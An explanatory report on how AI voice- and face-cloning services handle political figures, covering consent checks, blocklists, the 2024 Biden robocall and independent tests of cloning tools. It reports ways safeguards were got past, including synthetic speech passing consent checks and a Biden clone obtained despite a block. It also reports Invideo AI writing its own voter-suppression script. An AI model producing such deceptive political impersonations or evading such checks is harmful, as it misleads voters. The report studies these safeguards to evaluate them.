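# How AI companies police voice and likeness cloning of political figures

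## How a voice or face is cloned, and where a company can step in

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. A voice clone is made from recordings of that person, and a minute of speech is often enough. Image and video models can do much the same with a face. All these tools reproduce a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. They have many ordinary uses. Authors use them to narrate audiobooks in their own voice without booking a studio, and people losing their speech to illness use them to preserve their voice. The same tools can make a president, a candidate or a mayor appear to say something they never said.

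Much of this technology is offered to the public as a hosted service, in which a customer sends a request to a model on the company's computers and gets back an audio or video file. The company therefore has to decide how to handle requests to clone a political figure, meaning a candidate, an elected official or another holder of high public office. Companies set different limits on these requests.

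### From a recording to a voice

There are two ways to clone a voice. The older one is fine-tuning, in which engineers take a working speech model and train it further on recordings of one person. This adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it sounds more like that speaker. The newer way leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model a short sample of the voice at the moment of use. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces the move from the first method to the second, ending with systems that clone a new voice from seconds of audio without retraining.

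ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, offers both "professional" clones, which use fine-tuning, and "instant" clones. Its explainer *Voice cloning* recommends about half an hour of clean recordings for a professional clone. Limebear's guide *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* gives a range of 30 minutes to three hours of audio, plus three to six hours of processing. An instant clone takes about a minute of speech and is ready in moments, but it is less consistent. ElevenLabs says an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the customer asks for strong emotion.

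A minute of audio is enough because the model has already learned from many other speakers how voices vary, so it only has to work out where this one falls. A speaker encoder turns a recording of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length, called the speaker embedding. The speech model described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) uses a list of 192 numbers. Two recordings of the same person should give nearly the same list whatever the words, and recordings of different people should give lists that differ more. The generator then takes the text and the embedding and produces speech that matches both.

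A model can learn to clone a voice by training on pairs of recordings. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system trained on two different utterances by the same speaker, with one given as a reference and the other as the speech to produce. Because the words differ, the reference is useful mainly for the voice. The finished system needs no transcript of the sample and can reproduce the voice in another language.

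Some systems also accept the recording itself, converted into short codes, and continue from it as though it were the start of the new speech. ZONOS3-Mini accepts either the recording or an embedding. Its developers report that using the raw recording preserves the rhythm of the speech and the recording conditions, while using the embedding gives higher scores for similarity to the speaker.

Embeddings also make speaker recognition possible, which matters more for policing. Speaker recognition software compares two embeddings and judges whether they come from the same speaker. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), researchers used three such programs to score clones on 674 combinations of speaker and text, and their new system came closer to the real speakers than five dedicated voice cloners did. A company can run the same software on a customer's upload to check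 whose voice it is. The researchers built their system from a model that generated video and sound together but had no control over who was speaking, and they turned it into a voice cloner by adding one layer and a fairly short round of training.

### How a face gets into a video

The simplest way to clone a face is to type the person's name. Video models learn from captioned clips and images, so a model trained on many images of a famous person labelled with their name can generate the face when a customer types that name. This works better for presidents than for private citizens. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, it refused to make videos of public figures from text, according to *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

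A model can copy anybody's face, famous or not, from an uploaded photograph, because it takes the face from the picture instead of from its training. OpenAI at first restricted uploads that showed realistic people. By March 2026 it was accepting them from customers who attested that everyone pictured had agreed, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the Sora product a month later.

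The third route is an avatar, a stored digital version of one person that can be reused across videos, and creating one usually requires that person to take part. Google introduced avatars that look and sound like the user with its video model Gemini Omni, as described in *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Users must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. Administrators can also switch avatars off in Google's video editor for workplaces, according to the company's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). Sora had an equivalent called "characters", whose owners chose who could use them and could withdraw permission. This is an opt-in rule, because a likeness stays unavailable until its owner permits its use, whereas an opt-out rule leaves it available until somebody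 objects.

A customer might also want to start from genuine footage and change only the words. Gemini Omni can do this, but Google DeepMind is holding the capability back while it studies how to release it safely, according to its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026).

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer has a recording of a state governor and wants a clip of the governor giving voters the wrong election date. A hosted service can intervene at nine points, though few services use all of them with equal care.

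A company can first step in when a customer opens an account. ElevenLabs vets customers when they sign up, according to its *Safety* page, and according to an earlier version of the page, voice cloning was limited to accounts with verified billing details. These checks don't reveal what a customer intends to do, but they deter people who don't want to give their name, and they help the company trace a customer afterwards if the payment details are really the customer's own.

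The next place a company can step in is its written policy. OpenAI's usage rules for Sora prohibited using another person's likeness without permission and, separately, misleading others through impersonation. The governor clip breaks both rules. A policy stops only customers who read it and choose to follow it, but without one the company has no stated ground for refusing a request or closing an account.

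Then the company may ask whether the governor has agreed. The weakest consent check is self-attestation, in which the customer ticks a box claiming the right to clone the voice, so a customer who is willing to lie passes. In a stronger check, the customer records fresh samples, and software compares them with the uploaded audio. That should catch a stranger who uploads the governor's speeches, unless the software wrongly matches the two voices. ElevenLabs concedes that its verification cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the person who supplied it. The company's own descriptions also conflict on who faces the check. In its explainer, voice verification applies to both kinds of clone, but in Limebear's guide, instant cloning requires only a confirmation of consent.

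A service can check each upload or request against a blocklist of people whose voice or face it tries to refuse, which requires no cooperation from anybody. ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of celebrities and of other voices it considers high-risk. For Google's video model Veo, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describe a "Celebrity" filter that rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people, with an allowlist for approved projects. A governor may well be on such a list, but a mayor or a first-time candidate probably is not. Adding more names increases the number of innocent customers whose voices resemble someone on the list. A filter also cannot detect that an advertiser has paid to use a famous face, so it rejects the request unless the company makes an exception.

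The prompt filter checks the request before the model generates anything. It can recognise a well-known name or a plainly false statement about voting, but it does poorly with words that are harmless in themselves. For example, "The election is on Thursday" is true in some places and fraudulent in others, and the filter has no information about where the customer will send the clip.

A service can inspect its output after generating it. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran classifiers over video frames and audio transcripts, along with a model trained to reason about its content policies. It tested these defences with thousands of prompts from deliberate attempts to break the rules. In the category of prohibited political persuasion, they stopped 95.52% of the violating material and allowed 98.67% of the harmless material. OpenAI ran the test itself, and results from hostile prompts don't show the failure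 rate in everyday use. The category covers political persuasion in general, with no separate figure for fakes of politicians. Checking transcripts also misses the voice itself, because they record only the words.

A file that leaves the service may carry a provenance mark showing that AI made or edited it. Google puts an imperceptible watermark, SynthID, in every Gemini Omni video. OpenAI attached signed metadata to Sora's videos under an industry standard, C2PA, and put a visible moving watermark on many of them. Marks help people who think to check, but not a voter who hears a clone of the governor's voice on the phone, because a call doesn't transmit the file's metadata. A file without a mark may still be AI-generated, since other tools may not add one.

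Once a fake is circulating, the company can try to trace it to an account. ElevenLabs has said its systems can do this, and OpenAI kept internal image and audio search tools for matching videos to Sora. Each company can find only its own output, and somebody usually has to notice the fake first. After a robocall imitating President Biden reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024, Bloomberg journalists got the recording from the state attorney general's office and ran it through ElevenLabs' public detection tool, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

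The last resort is to ban the user. A ban stops that account from making more clips, and ElevenLabs says it also refers illegal activity to the police, but by then the clip has already been released. ElevenLabs used to promise permanent bans for users who violated its policies, but now says it bans persistent or serious violators.

A company can apply these checks only when the model runs on its own machines. A person who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to copy, can run it without the checks.

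### Why political figures are a special case

Fine-tuning calls for half an hour of clean speech, about the length of one address to a legislature, so a cloner rarely lacks material on a politician. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, point out that a politician's recordings also appear alongside the person's name, face and biography, which makes a politician easier to impersonate than, say, a voice actor whom few people could name. They collected 569 incidents involving synthetic voices from public databases and classed 150 of the victims as high-profile individuals. They also gathered reports directly from people affected, including a public servant who told them, "My voice and face are everywhere on the internet." The official said that the fakes had been grainy and obvious five years earlier but were now convincing,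 and that the official's wife had panicked several times.

Consent checks work poorly for political figures. They suit customers cloning their own voice or a colleague's. A campaign may clone its own candidate, but hardly any other customer will have the governor's permission, so a company that strictly enforces consent has in effect banned most uses of political figures. This does some harm, because not every unauthorised use is a fraud like the false election date. But a fake released the day before a vote can do its damage before a correction reaches voters, and the New Hampshire attorney general's office described the Biden robocall as an apparent attempt "to suppress New Hampshire voters".

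Much unauthorised use is criticism, though. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement from the summer of 2026 in which Governor Gavin Newsom of California operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks his successor. Newsom probably did not approve it, but few viewers are likely to mistake it for news footage, and it belongs to the same tradition as the newspaper cartoon.

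American courts have protected that tradition. California's AB 2839 let people sue over "materially deceptive" digital media that showed candidates saying or doing things they had not, if it was likely to harm their reputation or their chances of election. It exempted satire only if the satire carried a disclaimer. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but struck the law down because it went further than that interest required and was too vague. He also objected that it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that flattered them. Opponents of a similar law in Hawaii, where legislators had rejected an exemption for parody, won in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). In September, a federal judge in Montana sided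 with a political committee, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a company can refuse to clone anyone and can prohibit speech that a legislature cannot. A rule requiring the consent of the person being cloned is fairly easy to automate, but it blocks the Newsom advertisement along with the false election date. A rule against deception would allow the advertisement, but somebody would have to judge what an audience will believe. OpenAI has acknowledged that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content because so much depends on context.

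### The tool maker and the platform

Two kinds of company can act against a fake. The tool maker, whose model produces the file, sees the account, the uploaded sample and the request, and can refuse before the fake exists. The platform that spreads the file sees the caption, the account that posted the file and the size of the audience, but often doesn't know which tool made it.

Platforms have recently built deepfake detection tools for politicians. On 10 March 2026 YouTube extended its likeness detection to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, as Axios reported in *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The tool searches for a participant's face in AI-generated videos, and the participant can then ask for removal. YouTube warns in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that a match does not guarantee removal,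 because the company keeps parody and satire, including of world leaders. The system recognises only people who have enrolled and provided a reference of their face. TikTok launched a comparable tool in November 2026, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026).

Laws make the same division. A second California statute, AB 2655, would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Judge Mendez struck that one down too, Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed, and both sides had filed their briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from HLLI, the legal institute representing one of the plaintiffs.

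Some companies both make the generator and run the platform where people share its output. Google makes Gemini Omni and offers it inside YouTube Shorts, and the Sora app had a feed where users watched each other's videos. Other fakes never appear on a social platform. The Biden robocall reached voters by telephone, where there was no post to report and no likeness detection to find it, so the company whose tool generated the voice was one of the few that could have stopped it beforehand.

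## ElevenLabs: the Biden robocall and the list of blocked voices

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the robocall that imitated President Biden. It went out on the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies. The order draws on subpoenaed emails, text messages and a long interview with Kramer.

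### The robocall

In the recording, a voice like Biden's accused Republicans of pushing independents and Democrats into the Republican primary, called this "a bunch of malarkey" and urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election". It ended with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Biden's supporters were then asking Democrats to turn out and write in his name, so the call worked against him.

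Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed it to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs' website and had sent back two versions of the audio by 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150 on Kramer's behalf. The speed suggests the magician used an instant clone, since a professional one takes hours to process, though he may have prepared the voice beforehand. Kramer said the magician didn't know how the recording would be used.

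On the Friday, Kramer had already asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a Sunday-night robocall. On Saturday he sent it the audio and a list of likely Democratic voters, and on Sunday he told it which number to show on the recipients' caller ID. He wanted the number of someone connected with the Biden write-in campaign and found one in the campaign's federal filings. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the personal cellphone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. People who called the number back reached Sullivan, and one asked to be taken off the list. Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

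### Following the calls and the voice

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces calls for the phone industry, found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. The magician told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

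Identifying the tool that made the voice took more work. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*, report that when Bloomberg ran a recording of the call through ElevenLabs' public detection tool, the speech classifier, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from the company.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed the background noise and silence from the recording and cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces. Its researchers compared these with samples from more than 100 speech generators and concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had almost certainly produced the voice. When Bloomberg gave the classifier Pindrop's cleaned version, the score rose to 84%. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum indicated that the classifier can detect the company's audio only from the raw file, which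 voters, who heard the recording by phone, did not have. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, got a positive result from his own copy, so the result evidently depended on which copy was tested.

ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week, traced the recording to an account and suspended it, according to a person Murphy and colleagues quoted anonymously. The company would not comment on the case. Its tracing therefore worked, but only after outsiders had identified its software as the source. The tracing led to the person who made the clip, while telephone records led to the man who had ordered it.

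### Penalties and court cases

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of the gravity of the conduct. The offence was spoofing, which means using a misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call contains. The FCC treated the fake Biden voice as evidence of Kramer's intent. He never answered the charge. If he didn't pay within 30 days, the Justice Department would take over collection, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. Lingo, which told Fortune that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

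New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted arranging the calls and told jurors he had meant them as a warning about AI. His conduct at the time fits badly with that explanation. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and he said nothing publicly for a month.

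But the prosecution also had to address the message's wording. Prosecutors alleged that it suggested voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The FCC interpreted it the same way. A listener could also take "save your vote" as bad tactical advice, and it is unclear from the acquittal whether the jurors did.

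The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three individual voters sued Kramer in federal court, along with the three companies that had carried the calls. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment on all four claims, including violations of the Voting Rights Act and the federal robocall law. It awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls anywhere in the country. Because Kramer didn't contest the case, the judgment is a weaker precedent than the League's description of it as a landmark suggests.

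Neither the FCC's fines nor the League's lawsuit touched ElevenLabs. The company's response to the robocall was a matter of its own rules.

### From a parody exception to a ban

ElevenLabs had already tightened those rules once. In early 2023, after users of the message board 4chan circulated fake clips of celebrities such as the actor Emma Watson, the company barred free users from creating custom voices, announced a detection tool and promised to ban abusive accounts, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). So by January 2024 anyone cloning a voice there needed a credit card, though access cost only about $5, according to Biometric Update.

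ElevenLabs' policy at the time allowed clones of politicians for humour or mockery if it was "clear to the listener" that the clip was a parody. The robocall broke this rule, but ElevenLabs had little chance of noticing, because whether listeners recognise a parody depends on how the customer uses the clip after downloading it. The script itself contained no threats or false date.

After the robocall, ElevenLabs introduced a blocklist called No-Go Voices, which it said was meant to detect and prevent clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. It also told customers that political campaigning involving impersonation, chatbots or robocalls violated its terms. A blocked voice becomes unusable, and the customer may get a warning or lose the account, according to ElevenLabs' help page *What are No-Go Voices?*. Journalists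 obtained a Biden clone from the service after the company had announced the block, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) describes much stricter rules, in place by the eve of the November 2024 election. The company prohibited customers from mimicking the voices of candidates and elected officials, and the update contains no exception for parody. The company also prohibited campaigning in any voice, which covered promoting a candidate or an issue and asking for votes or money. A candidate who used a stock synthetic narrator for an advertisement would therefore have broken the rules. By then, No-Go Voices had grown to "hundreds" of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities.

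The new rule was easier to automate, but it also shut out satirists, whose clips the January policy had allowed.

For the 2026 elections, ElevenLabs describes the list even more broadly, as covering "public officials, political candidates, celebrities, and other widely recognized figures" (*Strengthening and protecting elections*, 2026). It says staff expand the list as new election cycles begin. The statement is mainly about safeguards and does not repeat the ban on campaigning. This doesn't prove that the company dropped the ban, but the 2024 wording is best read as the rule for the 2024 election.

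Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last revised on 9 October 2026, an attempt to break a rule counts as a violation even if it fails. Reviewers consider the content's purpose and context, and customers can appeal. The company can also require prior approval for risky uses that the policy doesn't mention. Government bodies at any level need written approval before they use the service, even for routine public notices.

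The revision came a few weeks before the American midterm elections and shortly after ElevenLabs released a new model, Eleven v4, on 28 September. The company promised more authentic and consistent voice cloning (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*). In October the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voter data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). This kind of fraud can work with the voice of a congressional candidate who has eager donors, as well as a president's, which gives ElevenLabs a reason to make the list longer.

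### How a voice blocklist works

ElevenLabs calls No-Go Voices proprietary and says only that it screens the audio samples customers upload for cloning. Such screens usually use speaker recognition. A company collects recordings of each person on the list, runs them through a speaker encoder and stores the resulting embedding. When a customer uploads a sample, the software computes its embedding and measures how close it is to each stored one.

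The common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and compares their directions. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Two recordings of the same person almost never score 1, because people vary their delivery and microphones differ, so the company has to choose a threshold. The service refuses an upload if it scores above the threshold against any voice on the list. Lowering the threshold blocks more genuine recordings of the senator, but also more strangers who sound like the senator.

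The software makes one comparison for every name on the list, so each added name is another chance of a false match, in which the software mistakes one person for another. Suppose the list has *N* people and each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, an innocent upload passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the service wrongly blocks it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

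For illustration, if the list contained 1,000 people and one comparison in 10,000 produced a false match, the service would block about 9.5% of innocent uploads. If one in 100,000 did, it would block about 1%. The table gives the same calculation for other list sizes.

| People on the list | Innocent uploads blocked, at one false match in 10,000 | Innocent uploads blocked, at one false match in 100,000 |
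|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

Few uploads are attempts to clone a politician, so most of the customers a blocklist stops may be innocent. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 uploads, ten are such attempts, and the software checks each upload against 1,000 names, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false match per name. If it catches nine of the ten, it also blocks about 950 innocent customers, so only about one refusal in a hundred is correct. A company could reduce wrongful refusals by sending matched customers to a further check instead of refusing them outright.

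Wrongly blocked uploads are a reason to keep the list short and limited to famous people. Each new name blocks roughly the same number of innocent users, whoever it belongs to. On the figures above, the 1,001st name would block about 90 more people in every million innocent uploads. If the name is a party leader's, adding it protects a voice that many people want to copy. If it belongs to a candidate for a county commission, those 90 people may lose their clones even though nobody was going to fake the candidate's voice. But a single fake may hurt the commission candidate more, since fewer reporters are around to expose it.

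Famous politicians' voices are also easier to add to the list. A president has thousands of hours of recorded interviews and rallies, while a first-time candidate may have only one amateur video. Candidates for local office also change at every election, and somebody has to find recordings of each new one and check that they are genuine.

In practice, false matches are concentrated among certain customers, which violates the formula's assumption that they are independent. A man whose voice resembles a listed senator's will probably fail the check on every attempt, while most people never notice it. ElevenLabs concedes that its safeguards may sometimes block well-intentioned users.

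### Where software and listeners disagree

A fixed threshold can do badly when the listed voices are hard to tell apart. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, built a list of 1,168 Japanese voice actors from about 63 hours of recordings and tested whether software could tell which of them, if any, a clone imitated. At one fixed threshold, a general-purpose model trained on English speech matched about half of the clones of unlisted people to a listed actor and missed 32% of one set of clones of listed actors.

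Moving the threshold would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. A model trained on Japanese voice actors did much better, cutting wrongful matches to between 1.5% and 10%, depending on the test. Kato concludes that such a system can help people find clones but shouldn't act against anybody on its own.

These rates would not carry over directly to No-Go Voices. Voice actors are unusually hard to identify, because trained voices are similar and each actor performs in many styles. Kato was also looking for finished clones, and attributes the misses to a systematic difference between synthetic and real speech. ElevenLabs screens the sample before it makes the clone, and that sample is usually a real recording. The false matches are more worrying for a blocklist, because politicians in one country may also sound similar in age, accent and public-speaking style. The large gain from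 a specialised model suggests that a company could do much better by tuning its software to the voices on its list.

A separate difficulty is that software and people don't always identify the same speaker. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and the clones were made with a commercial system from Cartesia, a competitor of ElevenLabs. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners judged them to be different people in 41% of responses.

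Much of that number comes from ordinary human error rather than a failure of cloning. Listeners who heard two genuine recordings of the same person judged them to be different people 31% of the time, so the clone added about ten percentage points. In most trials the listener could not name the speaker, and people are much worse at matching unfamiliar voices.

Tang and Groh then compared the listeners with 11 speech models. Setting aside chance disagreement between listeners, the best model explained 61% of the variation in their judgments. It matched the majority's verdict on 79% of the pairs, more often than 72% of individual listeners did. This model had a 12% error rate at identifying speakers, yet it agreed with listeners at least as well as models with error rates below 2%. A company that buys the most accurate speaker-recognition software therefore won't necessarily get the best predictor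 of whose voice the public will hear.

A blocklist therefore stops some clones that would have fooled few people and allows some that would fool many. This mismatch is probably worst for local candidates. Most voters have never heard a county commissioner speak, so a fake needs only a plausible voice and the right name. Even with Biden, Kramer supplemented the clone with the catchphrase and a New Hampshire phone number that belonged to a known Democrat.

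### Checks that do not need a list

ElevenLabs' consent check, Voice CAPTCHA, has the customer read aloud a newly generated script, then compares the live recording with the uploaded sample. Because the script is new each time, a customer can't simply play back an old speech. The software compares the recording with only one voice, so the chance of a false match doesn't grow with the number of people protected. At the illustrative rate of one false match in 10,000, a stranger who uploads a mayor's speeches has a one in 10,000 chance of passing. The check also protects people whom no one would think to put on a list.

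Voice CAPTCHA can wrongly reject customers who are cloning their own voices if the live recording differs too much from the sample because of a cold or a cheap microphone. It also protects only against customers who have to take it, which may not include those making instant clones, the kind that someone in a hurry, as Kramer was, would want. Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs cited Voice CAPTCHA and No-Go Voices among its safeguards when Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, audited voice-cloning companies.

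The other measures apply once a clip exists. ElevenLabs traced the robocall to an account, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the company had passed the customer's payment details to the New Hampshire authorities. The 2024 update also mentions human reviewers and a classifier built to detect political content. Such a classifier might have flagged Kramer's script, which mentions the primary, both parties and Donald Trump.

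The public speech classifier remains available, and ElevenLabs has added two kinds of provenance mark. In 2024 it was embedding C2PA metadata in its audio. It has since begun to use Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, and offers a free detector for it. A watermark is part of the sound itself, so it may survive when a file loses its metadata. ElevenLabs' 2026 election statement gives no figures on how well the watermark survives a telephone line. The Biden robocall, which the company's classifier scored at 2%, was telephone audio.

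### Politicians who want their own voice

If a senator is on a blocklist, the software will block the senator's own attempt to clone their voice as readily as a stranger's, and more accurate matching makes this more certain. But a clone may be the only way for a legislator who is losing the ability to speak to keep addressing a chamber in a recognisable voice. ElevenLabs says it has enabled lawmakers to "reclaim their voices" and continue working for their constituents. On 13 October 2026 it announced that Baroness Campbell, a member of the House of Lords, had given the first AI-voiced speech in the UK Parliament.

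Other uses are commercial or help a speaker reach more people. ElevenLabs announced in December 2025 that Melania Trump, the president's wife, had used a replica of her voice for the Spanish edition of her memoir. A politician could similarly use a clone to address voters in a language they don't speak, although the 2024 rules would have barred a candidate from doing so to ask for votes.

The obvious solution is an exception for people who prove who they are. Voice CAPTCHA could verify most politicians, but not someone whose speech has already failed, because that person can't read out a script in the voice on the old recordings. An employee has to check that person's identity and lift the block by hand. This is manageable for a handful of legislators, but it would be much harder with thousands of listed candidates, many of them asking in the same few weeks before an election.

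### What ElevenLabs publishes about enforcement

ElevenLabs has published few numbers that outsiders could use to judge any of this. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Bloomberg in January 2024 that five of the company's 40 people handled content moderation and that 99% of the uses it saw were positive. The company also said that customers had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If the other 1% of uses accounted for 1% of the audio, those five people were responsible for moderating about a year's worth of questionable speech. This estimate is crude because Staniszewski was speaking loosely, but it shows why the company relies on automated checks.

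The only figure for No-Go Voices is the "hundreds" of blocked people in the 2024 update. Neither that update nor the 2026 statement names the people on the list, so a candidate for a state senate can't learn from them whether the block applies. The 2024 update lists actions ElevenLabs may take, including removing voices, putting users on probation, banning accounts and reporting people to the authorities. The company's Safety page mentions only bans and referrals to law enforcement, and the 2026 statement mentions only "appropriate action". None of the three gives the number of times the company has taken any of these actions, the number of uploads the blocklist has refused, or the false-match rate. Without the last two figures, nobody outside the company can put real values into the formula for innocent uploads.

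Appeals could give a first indication of how often the software mistakes a customer for a senator, because those customers have good reason to complain. ElevenLabs invites customers to contest its decisions, but neither election statement gives the number who do or the number who turn out to be right.

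## Two tests of voice-cloning services and their consent checks

ElevenLabs does not publish how often its safeguards fail, but outsiders can measure some of this by opening an account and trying to clone someone's voice. In May 2024, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online disinformation, tried to clone politicians' voices at six services for *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). Researchers at Consumer Reports tried to clone the voice of one of the organisation's employees, also at six services, for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025. Four companies appear in both tests.

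### 240 false statements in politicians' voices

The Center's researchers chose the six cloning tools with the most web traffic that anyone could use: Descript, ElevenLabs, Invideo AI, PlayHT, Speechify and Veed. They also chose eight politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from the United States; Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer from Britain; Emmanuel Macron, the French president; Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission; and Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner. For each politician, they cut one public video down to about two minutes of speech and used that sample throughout.

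They then asked every tool for the same five statements in each voice. In four, the politician confessed to memory loss from strong medication, spending campaign money on personal expenses, having votes counted twice, or lying to win support. In the fifth, the politician told people not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations. A test counted as a safety failure if the voice was recognisable and at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people. That happened in 193 of the 240 tests, or 80%.

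| Service | Required a set spoken statement | Convincing clips, out of 40 | Unconvincing | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | No | 40 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | No | 40 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Yes | 38 (95%) | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | Yes | 34 (85%) | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 (68%) | 13 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | No | 14 (35%) | 1 | 25 |

The 240 tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 48 pairings of a tool with a politician, each tested with five sentences. This matters most for ElevenLabs. It blocked all 25 clips of the five American and British politicians, which amounts to five refusals, and its No-Go Voices list began with those two countries. For the three European Union politicians, it produced 14 convincing clips out of 15. Its overall rate of convincing clips, 35%, therefore depends on how many of the chosen politicians were on its list. If the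 sample had been eight French ministers, ElevenLabs might have done about as badly as PlayHT.

Descript, Invideo AI and Veed asked for a recording of a specific statement, so a politician's old speeches would not work. The researchers met this requirement with synthetic speech from another service, and it never stopped them outright in 120 tests. Of those 120 clips, 21 were unconvincing, compared with one of the 95 clips from the other three services. The requirement may have reduced quality, since a clone made from synthetic speech could well sound worse, but Veed and Descript may simply have been worse at cloning voices.

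Only Invideo AI refused to voice any statement because of its content. It refused the bomb-threat statement in two of the eight voices, but complied when the researchers asked again. It also added false claims of its own. When given one sentence about bomb threats for the Biden clone, it wrote and voiced a one-minute script that imitated Biden's speech patterns and urged people to stay at home. It did this by default, though customers could turn the feature off.

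The companies' written rules were a poor guide to these results. Veed prohibited political statements by its synthetic voices and any content meant for campaigning, yet its service produced 27 convincing fakes. Speechify banned deceptive clones made without consent but did as badly as PlayHT, which had no rule on consent, misleading content or elections. ElevenLabs' policy of 30 April 2024 prohibited impersonating candidates but still exempted satire. The rules the company described that November did not include this exemption.

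The 80% reflects the judgment of researchers who knew every clip was fake. They played none of the clips to the public, so the figure doesn't measure how many voters would be fooled. The Center campaigns for binding regulation of AI companies, so it had an interest in a high number. But it published the statements and the counts for each tool, which makes the result fairly easy to check, and the perfect scores for PlayHT and Speechify make it unlikely that generous judging explains the result.

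ElevenLabs told NPR that it blocked the voices of public figures "at high risk of misuse", acknowledged that more work remained and hoped competitors would add similar features (Huo, 2024, *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*). The other five companies did not reply to NPR before publication. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, argued that weak tools make the others more vulnerable because a clone made with one service can pass another's consent check.

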